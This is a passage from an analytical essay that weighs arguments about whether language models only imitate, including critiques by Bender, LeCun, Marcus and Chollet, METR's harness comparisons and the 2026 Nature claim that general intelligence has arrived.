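The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this kind of reasoning the redescription fallacy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). It concludes that a system lacks an ability because what the system does can be described in simpler terms. But describing a piano as hammers striking strings doesn't show that it can't produce harmony, and describing a brain as cells firing doesn't show that people can't think. A critic also has to show that a system of the kind described can't have the ability.

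The Markovian claim is a good example. In the strict mathematical sense, a language model with a fixed context length is a Markov chain, because its next-token probabilities depend only on the tokens in that context. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 2,000 allow about 10^9,398 possible full contexts, too many for any table to hold a separate entry for each, so the model must compute its probabilities some other way. The description is true, but it leaves open whether that computation involves anything like reasoning.

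Bender and Koller argued that no learner could get from form to meaning. One can reject this claim, but it is the kind of additional premise Millière and Buckner ask for. Without such a premise, "It's only statistics" redescribes the system without giving an argument.

### The same questions for the other side

The opposite mistake is to describe a system in grander terms than the evidence supports. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned colleagues against giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He suggested using a meaningless label such as "G0034" instead, so that they would have to convince people that the program understood something. The advice applies equally to the terms "world model" and "reasoning".

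Bender makes a related argument in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the term doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. This is a fair objection to Jensen Huang's announcement that general intelligence has arrived, because he didn't define it and so ruled nothing out. It is less fair to the bet between Marcus and Brundage, which lists ten tasks, or to Scott Alexander's forecast about embarrassing errors, which has a probability and a date. The "Sparks" paper falls in between, because it defined intelligence and reported failures, but no number of failures would have disproved its claim of sparks.

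Sutskever's statement that predicting the next token well means understanding the underlying reality can also be defended against any failure, because one can say that a model that misunderstands something doesn't predict well enough yet. Testing the statement requires measuring prediction and understanding separately. Vafa and colleagues did this with planetary orbits and found near-perfect predictions alongside nonsensical laws of force, though Liu and colleagues' models did represent the force. The general statement is therefore weakened but unresolved, as are several of the critics' claims.

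Some arguments that language models understand language also prove less than their supporters need. In a set of slides, Bender (2026) objects to Blaise Agüera y Arcas's use of Helen Keller's writings to argue that people don't need any particular sense to form concepts. She replies that he can't show that models have inner lives and relationships, and that the comparison dehumanises blind and deafblind people. The moral objection deserves an answer, but his point about concepts doesn't require models to have inner lives. It has a different weakness. Keller managed without sight and hearing, but she could touch things and spent her life among people, so her example doesn't show that a system can form concepts without any senses.

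Finally, defenders can explain away failures just as critics explain away successes, by blaming the prompt, the token limit or the software around the model. By the same rule of probability, someone who takes a success as evidence of understanding has to take a failure as evidence against it, unless there is a separate reason to discount the failure. For example, Apple's River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution, which anyone could establish without knowing the models' scores. The filter that removed most of the irrelevant clauses from the kiwi problems is harder to defend, because a language model chose which clauses to discard.

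## What each version implied about the distance to general intelligence

Critics often move from "language models only imitate" to "general intelligence is far off", but the second claim doesn't follow from the first. If general intelligence means competence across most intellectual tasks that people do, including unfamiliar ones, then a good enough imitator of capable people would have it. The full argument needs more steps:

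1. Language models imitate.
2. Imitation can't produce a certain ingredient.
3. General intelligence requires that ingredient.
4. Nobody will find another way to supply it for a long time.

Critics have mostly argued that language models lack something and that general intelligence requires it. They have left other claims unstated, including that the models are far from acquiring what they lack. That claim matters because a system can lack something essential and still be close to having it. For example, in 2023 other programs couldn't rely on the format of GPT-4's output, and a year later OpenAI had largely fixed this.

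Each version of the critique identifies a different obstacle to general intelligence. The first two rows of the table describe limits in principle, the next three describe missing components, and the last three describe weaknesses that training might remove.

| Version | What general intelligence supposedly requires | What someone would have to build | Could scale or reinforcement learning supply it? | Evidence in 2026 |
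|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone gives no meaning | Communicative intents | A participant in human communication | No, by Bender's definition | No test result could settle it |
| Models only recombine | New concepts | A model that invents them | Unknown | New proofs, but no clear case of a new concept |
| No world model | Predicting the effects of actions | A model of the physical world | Disputed | Good plans in text, but no robot that copes with an ordinary home |
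| No symbolic reasoning | Rules that hold for any content | A solver joined to the network | To a large extent | One model without tools plans about as well as a planning program |
| Only stored programs | Learning during use | Memory that lasts beyond the task | Within a task, yes | GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games |
| Blurred copy | Output better than the source text | Training on checked answers | Yes, where a program can check | Gains in mathematics and programming |
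| Recitation | Indifference to familiar wording | More varied training | Apparently | Disguised names cost Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6 per cent of its solutions |
| Imitated reasoning | Accuracy on long problems | Self-correction or an outside checker | To a large extent | Much longer plans, but accuracy still collapses on some puzzles |

### Limits in principle

Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, uses a short conversation to illustrate what she thinks text lacks. A wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks whether it is raining. B says yes. When A replies, "Oh, so you do think I should take my umbrella", B answers, "I didn't say that." B has publicly committed to the claim that it is raining, but A inferred the advice about the umbrella. Bender concludes that people make meaning together and that the meaning isn't in the text.

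On Bender's account, a chatbot that writes "I didn't say that" at the right moment has still committed to nothing, and more data wouldn't change that. But if a chatbot can handle the whole conversation correctly, then competence in conversation doesn't require meaning in Bender's sense. If general intelligence is defined to include that kind of meaning, "far off" is the wrong description, because no gain in ability would bring a model any closer.

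In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender rejects the idea that a system can be near to or far from general intelligence, because she thinks the term "AI" doesn't refer to a coherent technology. She distinguishes three kinds of generality: a system works on data it wasn't developed with, one type of algorithm suits many kinds of data, or an algorithm learns as flexibly as people do. She finds the third "far more problematic", since it assumes that data can represent everything about human experience. She also objects when companies market fluent text as a "nearly-there" solution in many fields.

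Her position is consistent, and anyone who cites her as evidence that general intelligence is decades away is adding a premise she doesn't hold. Her argument that "AI" lumps together separate, purpose-built systems holds for protein-folding programs and chess engines but is weaker for language models. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, for example, was general-purpose.

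Bender also makes a claim about ability, writing that work on language processing often stalls for lack of a general model of the world. Her example is the sentence "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence". A translator into French has to know who "they" are to choose the right pronoun, and the answer changes if "feared" becomes "advocated". She allows that patterns in text can approximate this, but says that the general case requires understanding. Like the 2020 claim about addition, this is a premise about what a task requires, and it could be tested with new sentences of the same kind.

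The recombination claim has a different problem. Models may never invent a concept, but most people don't either, and people do most of their intellectual work with methods they learned from others. A model limited to recombination might therefore count as generally intelligent even if it never started a new branch of mathematics.

### Missing components

LeCun grants that language models are useful and even superhuman at translation and some coding. But at the VivaTech conference he said that "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Alliancy reported the same view in September 2026. In April he had told an audience that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

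Yann LeCun objects that language models can't predict the consequences of their actions, plan, or model the messy physical world. French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on what comes after LLMs* describes his alternative, JEPA, which learns abstract representations instead of predicting every pixel. For example, when shown a glass falling off a table, such a system should predict that the glass will break, but not where each splinter will land.

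The unqualified claim that language models can't plan is hard to maintain now that GPT-5 has produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps. The claim about the physical world has held up better, since Brooks knew of no robot in mid-2026 that could get around an ordinary cluttered home. But robots could also be failing because of poor hands or too little data about touch. And if LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, the distance to general intelligence depends on how soon another approach works, which we can't infer from his criticism of language models.

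One can also think general intelligence is distant without thinking that models are parrots. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January that current systems were "nowhere near" general intelligence (Fortune, 2026).

The component Chollet considers missing is the ability to learn new skills during use. Better memory between moves was enough to bring Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 close to 100 per cent, which shows that a missing component can be a misleading measure of the distance to general intelligence. Still, learning a game in one session is different from getting better at a job over a year. A chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so lasting improvement would need either further training or notes that the model can reliably find and use later.

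Kambhampati proposes pairing the language model with a separate program that checks its plans and reports any errors, so that the model can try again. This provides a guarantee that training alone can't. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about a third of the new planning problems, and a user without a checker wouldn't know which answers to discard. The approach is limited to tasks with rules that a program can check, such as making a school timetable but not writing a letter of condolence. The proposal concerns how to build a reliable system and implies no particular distance to general intelligence.

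### Marcus and the argument from hybrid systems

Marcus thinks the missing component is symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules that apply to anything of the right form, as x + 0 = x applies to every number. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that combining such rules with neural networks is probably necessary for progress, though not sufficient. They point out that a network gives some probability to outcomes that break a rule, which is dangerous where safety depends on the rule. They also argue that logical reasoning has to work even when the symbols change, which suggests to them that a solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable". That now seems too strong, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, without any solver, planned almost as well when random strings replaced the names.

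Marcus also argues that the industry has already adopted his neurosymbolic approach without admitting it. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he describes a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, much of it one large IF-THEN statement, and concludes that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic" and not because of scaling. He also cites DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, and tools that let a chatbot run code, as examples of the approach.

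He is right about the DeepMind systems. DeepMind itself calls AlphaGeometry neuro-symbolic, and its deduction engine does part of the reasoning. The Claude Code example is much weaker evidence. Its IF-THEN statement is evidence that the product contains ordinary programming, as nearly all software does, but not that this programming made the product good. Belle and Marcus leave open in a footnote whether a Python interpreter counts as neuro-symbolic in the same way as a logical solver. If any program around a model counts, hybrids were bound to succeed, because nobody can use a language model without some software.

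METR, which measures what AI agents can do, tested what the program around a model contributes by keeping the model and changing the program (*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, 2026). It compared specialised programs with its own general ones by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in a simple loop that acts, checks the result and repeats. GPT-5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and in a program that generates several possible actions and picks the best-rated one. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7 per cent of the resamples, and Codex beat the other program in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

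This is good evidence against the claim that Claude Code's elaborate program made the difference, at least for agents working alone. But people usually work alongside Claude Code, and METR accepts that its versions of both products were unpolished. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post, argues that such programs produced much of the improvement people saw in practice. It mentions the "step-change" that many users noticed when Opus 4.5 and a major Claude Code update arrived together, but with that timing, users couldn't tell how much each contributed. Marcus could also reply that METR's simple loop is itself symbolic. That would justify the word "hybrid", but it wouldn't support his explanation of why Claude Code is better.

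Other comparisons keep the program the same and change the model. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the planning tests without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about twelve times as many problems as GPT-4.1. Added symbolic parts can't explain these gains. The gains also don't show that "scaling" in the narrow sense is enough, since reinforcement learning probably contributed a great deal.

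A robotics study from Tufts University gives Marcus better support. He reports in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that a hybrid with a symbolic planner solved a three-block Tower of Hanoi 95 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the best purely neural model. The hybrid also solved a four-block version, which it had not seen before, 78 per cent of the time, while the neural models never did. It used almost a hundred times less energy.

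Part of the gap at four blocks may come from the length of the task, which takes 15 moves instead of the 7 needed for three blocks. If every move is equally likely to succeed, a system that succeeds 34 per cent of the time at 7 moves would succeed about 10 per cent of the time at 15, so it could easily fail every one of a small number of attempts. Task length doesn't explain the large gap at three blocks, but the planner plausibly does. Marcus points out that the hybrid was built for this puzzle and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each task needs.

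Other critics of language models reject his remedy. Scientific American reports that LeCun has called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with neural-network learning. It also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who thinks that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". The critics agree that something is missing but not on what it is, so their agreement is hard to treat as an estimate of the distance to general intelligence.

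Marcus regards hybrids as a starting point and also wants richer knowledge, better reasoning and world models. He expects that general intelligence will not arrive in 2026 or 2027. His list makes that forecast reasonable, but we can't tell from it how long the remaining items will take.

### Weaknesses that training might remove

Sensitivity to wording and failure on long problems are the weakest grounds for predicting a long delay, because both have shrunk without a new kind of architecture. A critic who predicts a long delay from these weaknesses has to argue that the improvement will stop. Marcus (2025) offers a reason in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, arguing that reasoning models improved in mathematics and programming because developers can generate huge amounts of verified data there, and that the same method is unlikely to work in the open-ended world.

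This is a better argument about distance than the claim that models imitate, because it identifies where progress should slow down. Astra's success at unfamiliar games counts somewhat against it, although games also give clear feedback. A stronger test would compare how fast models improve in mathematics with how fast they improve at work that takes experts a long time to judge, such as management decisions or historical research.

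### The claim that general intelligence is already here

In a Nature comment of February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have general intelligence. They informally define it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and argue that we should judge machines by their behaviour, as we judge people. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation. The second includes gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues think models have reached the first two levels.

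Their best point is that critics often demand more of machines than of people, who don't have to be infallible or expert in everything to count as intelligent. They also reject the demand for fast learning, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of skill at chess, but Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, which the example leaves out.

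The weak step in the comment's argument is the generalization from a sample of tasks to almost all of them. As with the Potemkin tests, that inference works for people, but nobody has shown that it works for models. Judging machines "as we judge people" therefore assumes part of the comment's conclusion.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* collects philosophers' replies to the comment. Tim Maudlin argues that behaviour can't define intelligence, because a large enough look-up table could give every right answer without being intelligent. His argument works against a purely behavioural definition. He also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being impossibly large, but that assumes the models are unintelligent. Daniel Story points out that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses the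 demand for a body as biased towards humans. The comment cites Stephen Hawking to show that intelligence doesn't require movement, but Will Conner replies that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals.

Alfredo Vannacci's reply in Nature, *AI and the human mind* (2026), comes closest to the original mimicry critique. Vannacci argues that token prediction is a known mechanism that sufficiently explains what models do, so there is no need to infer intelligence. He thinks establishing general intelligence would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. No machine whose mechanism we knew could pass this test, however capable it was, and people would fail it too if neuroscience were complete. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also doesn't explain how it found a particular proof.

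In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that the comment weakens the original idea of general intelligence, which required flexible competence in new environments. They argue that different processes can produce similar behaviour, and cite pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, including new ones. They also describe a study in which models rated the reliability of news sources much as people did, but stayed confident when there was little evidence and people were more cautious.

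The news study is useful evidence of a weakness that matching answers can hide. But it contradicts their statement that behavioural similarity gives "no insight" into the underlying process, because the researchers inferred a different process from how the models behaved under uncertainty. Their economic evidence, a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, is less relevant because it depends on how firms adopt the technology as well as on what it can do.

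Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the comment to functionalism, the view that anything that plays the right role is a mind, regardless of what it is made of. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and that the question itself is the larger problem. Neither objection concerns which tasks a model can do.

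### Why "not a mimic" doesn't mean "close"

Defenders of language models make the opposite mistake when they treat evidence against mimicry as evidence that general intelligence is near. The planning program Scorpion Maidu follows a real procedure, but it can only plan. Othello-GPT has an internal model of the board, but this does not bring it closer to general intelligence. Anyone who concludes that a model is close to general intelligence because it reasons must also assume that this ability will extend to the remaining tasks and be reliable enough to use there.

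Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares today's models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but already a general-purpose machine. Later computers only improved on it, and the essay argues that today's models are general in the same way. Forrester similarly describes general intelligence as here but "just barely competent".

Alan Turing precisely defined a universal computer, and one can prove that such a machine can run any program, given enough time and memory. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing would have applied the same idea to intelligence. The analogy obscures the lack of any comparable proof that a language model which can write software and prove theorems will learn to run a hospital ward with more of the same training.
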